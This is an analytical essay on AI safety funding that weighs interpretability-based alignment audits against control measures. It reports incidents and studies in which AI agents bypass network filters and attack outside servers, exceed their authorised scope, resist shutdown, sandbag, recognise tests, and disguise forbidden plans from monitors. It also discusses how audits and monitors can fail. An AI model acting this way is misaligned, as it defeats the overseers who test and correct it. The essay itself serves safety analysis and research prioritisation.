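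After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol did so 48% of the time without the usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Attacking the wrong target is an action, so it should be visible whatever the model writes. But Astra may have recognised the test, and Mythos 5.1's sandbox results show that a single result of zero is weak evidence.

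Anthropic has a related worry that Mythos 5.2's suspicion of being tested makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) highlights a white-box measurement in the model's system card. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored how strongly the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. The link was strong enough to count in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

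cheema's complaint is that Anthropic does not estimate what this awareness did to the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. If it merely made the model more careful with its wording, the audit results still mean something. If it stopped the model from doing harm, they mean very little. The interpretability tools might also be overstating the figure, since descriptions of a model's activations often contain false claims.

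Both findings weaken black-box audits and the monitors meant to catch what those audits miss, so the two are more likely to fail together. OpenAI concludes that the field needs auditing techniques that don't rely only on the chain of thought.

The allocation formula gives a rough idea of how this could affect a budget. With a 50% chance that auditing matures and hedges that would remove 30% of the risk, the best share for audit tools was 50%. If hedges would remove only 20% of the risk, that share rises to 69%. However, this assumes that auditing's chance of maturing stays the same, and nothing about Astra makes interpretability easier. The need for white-box tools has grown faster than the evidence that they can meet it. The safest investment may be white-box research that serves both audits and control, such as work on probes.

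### Promises, accords and audit duties

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, used to commit the company to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. If the company couldn't make a model safe enough, it had to pause. A new version dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

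The April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* explains the change as a collective action problem. The total risk depends on all developers. If one pauses development to build protections while others continue without any, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

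This is a serious argument, and it applies to anyone considering stopping alone. But a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing is difficult, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it had to keep it. If every developer waits for the others, nobody stops. Anthropic partly answers this with commitments that apply when it can be confident that its relevant competitors are doing the same, but it would need some way of inspecting them to have that confidence.

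The pause commitment did not last long enough to be useful as a hedge. A company can withdraw a voluntary promise when outsiders would most want to rely on it. If Anthropic is right about competition, a funder should prefer work on rules that bind several developers at once.

President Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

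With today's methods, an outside auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but checking a model for hidden goals requires tools that may not exist yet. The accord is a much weaker hedge if it depends on that kind of check. Similarly, an auditor working under Illinois's SB 315 can confirm that a developer ran the tests it promised to run, but can't currently certify that a model that passed them has no dangerous goals.

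Anthropic's own recommendations for the industry vary in the same way.

| Rule | What somebody has to show | Need for audits that detect misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's recommendation on chemical and biological weapons | Neither users nor thieves can get significant help from the model | Little |
| Anthropic's recommendation on sabotage by AI | The model won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Little while models lack the ability, more as they gain it |
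| Anthropic's recommendation on automated research | The model has no dangerous goals, or is otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe | High |
| White House accord | The company has internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Depends on what the auditor examines |
| Duty to report incidents | What happened | Little |

The need for audits grows as models become more capable. Anthropic expects that the case that models won't commit sabotage can at first rest mostly on what they are unable to do. Later, the case will probably need evidence that they aren't inclined to deceive or sabotage. By the time AI can automate research, AI systems may also produce much of the evidence about their own safety, and Anthropic wants assessors to consider that a model may have manipulated that evidence. Anthropic admits that it can't guarantee success with a technology that may increasingly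 be able to detect and manipulate tests.

Company audits are still worth having. In June, an outsider could have found two of the weaknesses behind the Hugging Face incident by asking OpenAI whether its monitors covered internal tests and who had the authority to stop a test. Neither question requires knowing what goes on inside a model.

Outside investigation after the incident also helped, within limits that OpenAI set. Three investigators spent six days at the company and received about 1,300 transcripts. The agreed scope excluded the earlier events in training and OpenAI's own response, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR acknowledges that it knew a critical report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. A legal duty to admit investigators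 would remove some of that pressure. METR calls on companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Pauses and withheld releases

OpenAI limited its own progress several times in 2026. In August it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI also moved staff to security and alignment, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It says this work came at "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

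The pause gave OpenAI time for repairs, but they were not enough. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. In both accounts, OpenAI was responding to what its agents had done to real systems.

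OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is a success for a hedge, because the company gave up a finished product before customers could use it. It is also a success for auditing in the broad sense, because black-box tests of behaviour led to the decision.

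A model that recognised those tests and behaved well until they ended would have gone on sale. A limit that depends on failed alignment tests therefore stops only models that misbehave openly. Training models until they pass could make this worse if some learn to recognise the tests instead of learning to stay in scope.

If alignment tests were uninformative, developers would need another trigger for action. They could wait for an incident, as OpenAI did in August, but by then someone has already been harmed. They could require positive evidence of safety before every release, but that would block nearly all releases until some method can supply such evidence. The remaining option is to act based on a model's capabilities.

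In April, Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release. thezvi explains in *Claude Mythos* that the model would have given attackers previously unknown ways into essentially all the world's software. The decision didn't depend on whether the model had bad intentions. OpenAI has stricter protections for Astra partly because of a similar finding, that the model had reached the Critical level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework.

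Capability tests have an advantage over alignment tests because a model can't easily fake an ability. A test that finds a dangerous ability is therefore believable even if the model knows it is being tested. But a model can hide an ability, so a low score may be due to sandbagging. Astra can underperform undetected when told to, which makes low scores harder to trust and is another reason to want audits.

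A company that both sets a capability limit and judges whether its models have reached it has an obvious interest in the answer. In April, Anthropic's threshold for automated research included a doubling of the pace of AI progress, if AI's own contribution could plausibly explain much of it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an update to that threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold. The blogger thezvi disagrees, citing a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly up to three times, though with a somewhat different internal model. The estimate doesn't settle the dispute, because faster research is not the same as faster overall progress.

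| Limit | Trigger | Main commercial cost | Works if alignment tests are uninformative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview | Cyber capability | Sales to the general public | Yes |
| OpenAI pauses training in August | The attack on Hugging Face and Astra's capabilities | Delayed research and diverted staff | Yes, but mostly after the harm |
| OpenAI pauses again in September | Agents' actions outside their limits | Delayed research and interrupted internal use | Yes, but only after a breach |
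| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Failed tests of staying in scope | Sales of a finished model | No |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos 5.2 to approved users | Cyber and biology capability | Blocked requests and slower access | Yes |

A training pause is probably the most expensive of these over time, because it also delays every later model. A withheld release loses the sales of one model while the company keeps selling the previous one. Restricted access costs even less. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can buy Fable, and organisations with a suitable purpose can apply for Mythos. When Fable blocks a request about hacking or biology, a weaker Claude model answers instead.

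Even this drawback creates pressure to loosen the limit. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust, which would mean the drop came from blocking fewer harmless requests. Anthropic also lets enterprise customers use Mythos 5.2 through its code-security product without needing approval under its programme for cyber users.

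The limits that slow a company's research least also cover fewer risks. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never going to be released, so withholding it from customers would have changed nothing. Only a limit on training or internal use could have prevented the attack, and those limits do slow research.

### How independent the hedges are

In its August risk report, Anthropic argues that monitoring and containment are "likely" to prevent catastrophe from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in particular situations. It considers these hedges only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe if a model were misaligned across situations and nobody had noticed. For this case, Anthropic relies more on its claim that such misalignment is very unlikely, which it bases partly on its alignment assessment.

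So the protection is weaker where the audit has failed. This may be because developers use AI models to read the logs, and a flaw shared by a whole family of models could affect the monitor too.

Physical and network isolation, the authority to stop a run, incident reporting and capability thresholds depend least on auditing. Chain-of-thought monitors are in between, because they need no audit to operate but rely on the same written evidence as a black-box audit. Release decisions based on alignment tests, and rules that require proof of a model's good intentions, depend on auditing almost completely, so funding them does little to hedge against audits failing.

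Suppose half of what hedges achieve depends on auditing having matured, and there is a 50% chance that it will. The best share of the budget for audit tools then rises from 50% to 64%, because hedges are worth less on average. But if auditing fails, an even split removes only about 11% of the risk instead of 21%. Someone who mainly fears that outcome should put more into hedges that don't depend on auditing, even if that removes less risk on average.

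Defenders of control can reply that a hedge can be useful even if it sometimes fails. OpenAI's barriers delayed the agents, which needed three days to get from the internet into Hugging Face's servers. Its logs let investigators reconstruct what had happened and why, and the company used what it learned to build a new test, change its training and rewrite its emergency rules. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Developers may learn more from a weak barrier that fails while models can still do only limited damage than from a strong one that nobody has reason to question.

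The reply is right about evidence, but time helps only if people act on it. OpenAI had more than six weeks between the first forbidden internet access and the attack on Hugging Face. The lessons also depended on the agents writing down their plans in plain language. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the outside investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If later models reveal less in their reasoning, as Astra already does, investigators will learn less from each leak unless white-box tools can recover what the models no longer write down.

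## What experts say about the odds of auditing maturing in time

Funders rely partly on expert judgement to estimate how good audit tools will be in 2030, because results from 2026 can't show this. Most of those experts have a career, a company or a rival method at stake.

### Amodei's bet

The best-known forecast is in Dario Amodei's essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", a check-up that would very probably reveal a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, retrain it to fix what they found, and scan it again. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability, on its current course, will reach this point within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035.

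His confidence came from recent results. SAEs had let Anthropic find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Researchers had also started to trace circuits, groups of features that work together in steps. When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas triggers one for Texas, which helps trigger one for Austin.

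Amodei acknowledged that much remained to be done. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the 30 million found so far are at most about 3% of them. Anthropic had traced only a few circuits, by hand, and he expects a model to contain millions.

In the same essay, he writes that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. If they arrive in 2027 and the MRI is ready in 2030, there would be a three-year gap in which very powerful AI exists without it. With the least favourable of his dates, 2026 and 2035, the gap would be nine years.

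Amodei proposes speeding up interpretability research and gaining more time for it. Companies, universities and independent researchers would put more people and money into the field, and governments would encourage them by requiring companies to disclose their safety practices. Governments would also restrict chip exports to China. Amodei thinks this could give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to get interpretability ready before they build the most powerful systems.

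By his own dates, buying time would not be enough. Even if the United States used all of a two-year lead, it would cover only two of the three years needed in the most favourable case, so faster research would have to make up the rest. A lead over China also would not stop American companies from racing one another. Anthropic had committed to pause whatever its competitors did, but has since dropped that commitment.

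A funder has to combine the two dates to estimate *p*, the chance that auditing matures in time. Suppose the funder reads Amodei's bet as a 0% chance of a working MRI by 2027, 40% by 2032 and 80% by 2035, and thinks dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive in each of those years. Then *p* is the average of the three chances, 40%, and the best share for audit tools in the earlier example is 39%. If the funder were instead certain that dangerous AI would arrive in 2027, *p* would be zero.

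Forecasts like Amodei's can seem better supported than they are when other people repeat them. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, says that "AI companies" project it could take 5 to 10 years to understand models reliably, while "experts" think human-level AI could arrive as early as 2027. It cites only Amodei's essay for the first claim and only a 2025 publication by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues for the second. The memo adds no independent evidence about how soon auditing will work.

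### The target for 2027

Amodei also announced Anthropic's goal of reaching the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, about three years before the earliest date in his own forecast. He may have meant a lower standard than the full MRI, or Anthropic may have set a goal it knew it could miss. Either way, a company's target is a poor estimate of *p*.

Anthropic's published results from 2026 fall well short of the target. Agents sometimes find most of the planted behaviours in AuditBench, but the benchmark doesn't count false alarms. The audits of Mythos 5 before its release gave no warning of how badly it could behave. In September, Anthropic still trusted its models' written reasoning more than its interpretability results. Even a success would be hard to confirm, because nobody has a full list of a real model's flaws.

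The best evidence of progress is still the experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers explain their change of direction, reports that the model's misalignment score on Anthropic's existing tests rose from 0% to roughly 8% with the suppression. Interpretability fixed a flawed test in this case, but the result still depended on somebody having written a test for the right kind of misbehaviour.

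### Nanda's doubts about high reliability

Neel Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) challenged the case for relying on interpretability a few weeks after Amodei's essay. Nanda runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to reverse-engineer what happens inside models, but he wrote in a personal capacity. He doesn't expect current lines of research to produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, with or without interpretability. He tentatively suggests that "highly reliable" could mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

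Nanda used to accept the usual argument for interpretability, that a deceptive model can give testers the answers they want but can't easily fake its internal processing. He now thinks this argument applies a stricter standard to black-box tests than to interpretability. Concepts overlap inside a model, and the best tools for separating them make errors. To clear a model, an auditor also has to show that it contains no machinery for deception, and even someone who understood 99% of the model wouldn't know whether the other 1% contained any.

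One reader suggested getting around this problem by running only the part of a model that researchers understand. If they understood 99.9% of it, they could leave out the rest, along with any deception it contained. Another reader replied that existing explanations cover at most about 20–50% of the small parts of models they are meant to explain. An SAE's reconstruction may also carry information that is missing from its labels, so researchers could copy the deception into the part they think they understand.

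In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Nanda gave an example of how easily researchers can misread what they find inside a model. A team had edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and, when asked how to get there, gave train directions to Rome. The edit may only have drowned out the old fact with a much stronger new one, though it looked as if the team had replaced the old fact. If someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model would answer Rome. An auditor who made the same mistake could certify that a model had forgotten how to make a bioweapon when its training had only suppressed the knowledge.

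Simple black-box methods can also work better than their critics expect. Nanda's team investigated a model that had resisted being shut down, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its chain of thought and found that it was trying to finish the maths problems in its instructions. When they told it that allowing the shutdown was more important, it stopped resisting. They had planned to use interpretability but ended the project there.

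According to Wiblin, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision for mechanistic interpretability is "probably dead". His view of the field's value has gone from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal". He also thinks the field is probably too popular compared with other alignment research, although it still needs people.

This change of view affects which audit projects to fund, but it needn't change the total budget for audit tools. In the allocation formula, a 10% chance of removing 90% of the risk is worth the same as a 90% chance of removing 10%. Someone hoping for the first outcome should fund research that might one day explain a whole model, while someone expecting the second should fund tools that auditors can use soon. The case for hedges is also stronger under the second view, because even successful auditing would leave most of the risk in place.

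A control researcher who commented on Nanda's post agreed with most of it but thought he relied too much on chain-of-thought monitoring, which may stop working if future models reason in a form that people can't read. The researcher also pointed out that a developer that detects a deceptive model may also have to convince other people that the model is deceptive, or find a safe way to keep using it, and interpretability doesn't obviously help much with either.

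The problem of convincing others is partly solvable. An executive who has to shelve a valuable product will probably find a record of the model sabotaging something more persuasive than a chart of its features, but investigators may be able to use the chart to choose which situation to test. Using a model that is known to be deceptive requires control measures. A successful audit therefore makes some hedges more necessary, because the developer has to act on what the audit finds.

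### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that it is too early to give up on fully understanding neural networks. He compares current methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, where each experiment gives a little information that may mislead. A proper debugger shows the program's whole state and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. A full explanation of a network could likewise let researchers distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same behaviour, such as whether a model is honest or scheming.

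His other reason is that future AI will probably be very different from today's models. A safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Someone who knows why it works has a better chance of noticing when the conditions it depends on no longer hold.

Gao also thinks researchers can measure progress towards this goal. They can write an explanation of when a feature activates, replace the feature's real activations with the ones the explanation predicts, and check whether the model still performs as well. For a circuit, they can disrupt everything outside it and check whether the behaviour persists. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker ones for now.

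The weaker tests do show progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a small model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500 in total. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. However, it trains its models from scratch to be easy to interpret, so the approach may not help with the models that companies sell. Gao hopes it could lead to an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and that studying this version would teach researchers how to explain larger models.

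He concedes that full understanding "might not even be possible". One commenter on his post thinks it isn't, because a model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Looking up only the relevant details wouldn't be enough, since the researcher would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. Models can also compensate when researchers disable a component, which makes it hard to tell what the component was doing. The commenter still wants this research in the overall portfolio because it may produce new tools and is more likely to apply to future AI.

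Others disagree about how to judge such research. Pragmatists prefer to test it on a task that matters now, such as detecting deception better than a black-box method that takes little effort. Critics reply that researchers will then drop any work that doesn't raise their score on the task, even if it helps them understand how models work. The critics add that these researchers would have to do the extra work of studying a model's internals while competing with methods that don't require it.

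The critics are right that a short-term test can reject research that would become useful much later. But without some intermediate test, a funder can't tell slow progress from none. Gao's measurements are a compromise, because they test whether an explanation is correct without requiring it to be useful yet. Deadlines are still a problem. Another supporter of ambitious work thinks research should count as "promising" if it could lead somewhere with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of help from AI. That standard was reasonable in 2015, but it is reasonable now only for someone who thinks there is a fair chance that dangerous AI will arrive after the mid-2030s, or who expects AI to shorten the work.

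Companies that sell interpretability are more optimistic. Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, argues in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that models contain more order than their size suggests. Researchers have recovered a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Others found that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by rotation. Ho also points out that biologists have learned a great deal from imperfect measurements, while AI researchers can measure everything in a model and repeat any experiment.

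Easy access to the data may not be enough. A commenter on Nanda's post who has experience in neuroscience thinks better measurements wouldn't remove that field's fundamental problems, and that interpretability shares them. Ho's examples also involve models representing facts about the world, but an auditor needs to know what a model will do, which could be much harder to read from its activations.

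Goodfire has a commercial reason to be hopeful and to call for "radically more" investment, though Ho acknowledges that success isn't guaranteed. His best argument for a funder is that the field is small. He guesses it had fewer than 150 full-time researchers in 2025, while Nanda estimated a couple of hundred people. If either estimate is right, slow progress so far is weaker evidence that the problem is impossible than it would be in a large field.

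### Sceptics of mechanistic interpretability

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reach the opposite conclusion from the same record. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that AI models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and that nobody understands such systems by tracing every part. Meteorologists, for example, don't follow individual molecules. A modern model's weights take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to understand has to leave out almost everything, and it will tend to leave out rare cases, where many of the risks are.

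They also list methods that attracted excitement and then disappointed:

- Saliency maps claim to show which parts of an image influenced a model's decision. In 2020, researchers found that some maps barely changed when they replaced layers of the model with random numbers, so the maps can't have depended much on what the model had learned.
- In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to a clear pattern. The pattern vanished when they used a different set of sentences.
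- In 2023, Google DeepMind spent months tracing how its Chinchilla model performed one task. The explanation became less accurate after a slight change to the format of the questions.
- SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that funders should scale down mechanistic interpretability and plan on the assumption that it will fail. Their argument about compression is strong against certifying that a model has no dangerous flaw, but weaker against a modest audit, because an auditor can find a problem without explaining the rest of the model.

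The sceptics prefer representation engineering, which involves finding meaningful patterns of activity across many neurons and changing them to make a model, for example, more honest. Hendrycks helped to develop it, so he too has an interest in where the money goes. Representation engineering is also a white-box method, closely related to probes and steering. A funder who accepted the sceptics' whole argument would therefore move money from one kind of audit tool to another and wouldn't necessarily spend less on audit tools overall. Nanda's experience partly supports this move, since he also reports that probes have beaten more sophisticated techniques.

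*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by a Stanford researcher, warns against dismissing a whole field because of its record. The researcher saw natural language generation go from a niche topic to the centre of AI, and reinforcement learning go from deeply unfashionable to highly popular in 2022. These examples show that a neglected method can recover, but not how often that happens, because people are more likely to remember the fields that recovered.

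### Whether AI researchers could speed up auditing

Most of these forecasts are about research by humans. Nanda excluded from his forecast the possibility that huge numbers of AI systems would do interpretability research before superintelligence arrived, because he didn't feel able to predict what they would achieve. Anthropic has begun to test how much AI can contribute to alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that AI agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

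In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten known problems to fix, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program then scored the result, and the agents could see one another's scores before trying again.

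A method's score was the share of the gap between the original model's performance and perfect performance that it closed. The researchers combined three to five benchmarks so that a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve on even one. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The agents' leading methods reduced all ten problems, including on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's summary. The comparison favours the agents because they could make about 150 attempts and keep the best, while the humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it. The agents' best method for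 deception was only 20% better than the best human one.

Even so, each agent cost only about $4 an hour to run, whereas the researchers paid their human participants $150. The agents also did no better when they started from a human's idea, so the shortage of experienced researchers may soon matter less for problems like these.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours of work, the resulting model closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But the test covered only the ten problems that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so it doesn't show that the resulting model was nearly as well aligned overall as the released one.

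All of this concerns fixing known problems, whereas an alignment audit looks for unknown ones. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure has no benchmark. They also warn that their results may not carry over to research that people find hard to check. They cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument that automated researchers can be dangerous in such work because flawed human judgement may let their errors through. One of their examples of hard-to-check research is getting a model to reveal what it knows, which is very close to the purpose of audit tools.

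Developers could make part of audit research measurable by having agents build tools to find planted flaws, but the tools could overfit to the way those flaws were planted. When Chen and colleagues let their agents optimise for only one benchmark, the resulting fix didn't generalise, and an audit tool tuned on a single collection of models with planted flaws might have the same weakness. In one small attempt to automate this kind of work, Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for a better way to use their white-box tools, and it found none.

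A monitor also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model hoping to get a better score by chance. In eight cases, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The researchers reported no methods from these attempts, and the agents often wrote down what they were doing. A future agent that hid its reasoning and tried to help its successors pass inspection could do more damage by building a blind spot into an audit tool, and other agents of the same model family might not notice it.

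Automation helps auditing mature in time only if it speeds up auditing more than it speeds up the arrival of dangerous AI. Suppose audit tools need six more years of work at today's pace and dangerous AI is four years away. If automation doubles the speed of both, the tools take three years and dangerous AI takes two, so the tools are still late. If it doubles only the speed of auditing, the tools are ready a year early.

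There is some reason to expect that auditing will not mature in time. Chen and colleagues could test many ideas because each took about half an hour of training. More serious failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see them. Capability researchers usually get faster feedback. A funder can improve the odds by paying for quick, varied tests of audit tools, since automated researchers will make the most progress where they can measure it.

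### Disagreements about facts and about standards

Experts have been more willing to estimate the odds of catastrophe than the odds that auditing will mature in time. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even with no further progress on alignment. Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the risk from misalignment to 7%.

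These estimates refer to different outcomes under different conditions, so a funder shouldn't average them. They are also little help in dividing a budget. Halving the total risk halves the value of both audits and hedges, which is a reason to spend less on safety overall but doesn't change the best split in the formula.

The researchers in the Transformer article are more useful on what remains untested. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, says the field is still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Greenblatt and Leike's colleague Evan Hubinger also regard overseeing smarter-than-human systems as the crucial problem. Some other researchers are relaxed about alignment because developers can learn from each model's failures, but that works only while the failures are visible and survivable.

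Much of the apparent disagreement about auditing comes from people using different standards of success.

| | Expectation | Standard of success |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A reliable "MRI for AI" between 2030 and 2035 on the current course | Very probably finding a wide range of problems |
| Nanda | Useful tools, but no highly reliable check on superintelligence from current research | Perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe |
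| Gao | Progress on small models, with full understanding possibly out of reach | Explanations accurate enough to stand in for parts of the model |
| Hendrycks and Hiscott | Failure of the mechanistic approach | Explanations that hold up in rare cases and improve safety |

Amodei and Nanda could both be right. Suppose that in 2032 an audit catches 80% of dangerous models. Amodei could fairly say that it detects most problems. Used alone, though, it would let through 20%, which is 200 times the 0.1% allowed under Nanda's figure. To meet Nanda's standard, developers would need independent hedges that stopped 99.5% of the catastrophes the audit missed.

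Asking experts whether auditing will "work" is therefore not very informative, and a better question would specify a test. For example, a funder could ask for the chance that, by the end of 2028, auditors given 100 unfamiliar models will identify at least 80% of the flawed ones and wrongly flag no more than 5% of the sound ones. Asking the same people about a 99.9% detection rate would show how much of their pessimism depends on the standard.

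Some disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same test. Ho expects models to have an underlying order that people can understand, while Hendrycks and Hiscott think much of a model's behaviour may have no short explanation. Researchers can help resolve this disagreement by checking whether Gao's explanations still work on larger models and unusual inputs. Amodei and Nanda also disagree about how much better internal evidence is than behavioural evidence at exposing a model that is trying to deceive its auditors. Planted flaws offer only a limited test of that, because today's model organisms don't invent new ways to defeat researchers' tools.

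## How laboratories and funders have divided their effort

Laboratories and funders have to spend money before the experts agree, and their choices are also evidence about which research is likely to work. A laboratory that keeps a team on interpretability for three years loses three years of that team's work if the research fails, while an expert who wrongly predicts that it will succeed loses little. The people who decide whether to continue have also often seen unpublished results.

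But the same decision can have several explanations. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an argument between Dario Amodei and the policy advocate Nathan Calvin about what Anthropic's choices reveal. Calvin listed its $500 billion in computing deals, its spending on faster AI research and its dropped commitment to pause. Amodei listed choices that had disadvantaged the company, such as delaying Mythos and filtering biology requests very aggressively, and pointed out that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each.

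Safety work can also help a business. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Amodei as saying that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals take more interest in a practice once a few candidates have turned them down over it. A laboratory might therefore keep a famous interpretability team partly because the team attracts staff. Even a laboratory that wasn't worried about catastrophic risk would pay for some monitoring, because monitors protect its products and network.

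Laboratories rarely publish what they spend on each kind of safety work. Outsiders see papers, policies and lists of goals, which probably overstate the effort spent on interpretability and understate the effort spent on security and monitoring, since publishing the details of a defence helps attackers. Spending may also not reflect a laboratory's current priorities, because changing direction is difficult and the laboratory may go on funding work it would not choose if it were starting again.

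### Google DeepMind's turn to practical problems

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that over the previous year it had moved away from trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. It now chooses problems it thinks developers must solve for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) to go well.

The team starts with a real goal, which it calls a North Star, and looks for a proxy task, something it can measure now that should track progress towards that goal. It then tries simple methods before complicated ones. In a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda gave the example of a goal to stop future models from thinking that they are in a test. Researchers can't experiment on models that don't exist yet, but they can measure whether a method works on today's models. The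 team judges a proxy task by asking whether success would make it believe it was closer to the goal.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives two sets of reasons for the change. The first is that rapid progress in AI had created new problems and opportunities. The second is that the field's record suggested incomplete understanding of a model could already be useful, while near-complete understanding still seemed far out of reach. The team's disappointing experience with SAEs contributed to this second judgement. The team now thinks the best argument for the new approach is that it seems likely to do more good.

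For a funder, this decision and Nanda's own change of view bear more on which white-box research to fund than on the total budget for it. The researchers did not leave for control or governance, and they chose their new problems partly by asking where people with their skills and tools could contribute most. They also said that ambitious reverse-engineering might still work with more time and investment, and that they didn't want other people to stop.

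Some readers objected to the reasoning itself. One argued that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin would have done badly if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. For a funder who shares Toby Ord's broad range of dates, the first argument is a reason to keep paying a few researchers who can't yet say how their work will be useful.

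A long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability thanked Nanda for publicly announcing a change of direction, because most people change direction quietly. If that is right, the public record omits many projects that laboratories tried and dropped, and a funder who relies on it will overestimate how well the surviving methods are doing.

### Anthropic's roadmap and its interpretability team

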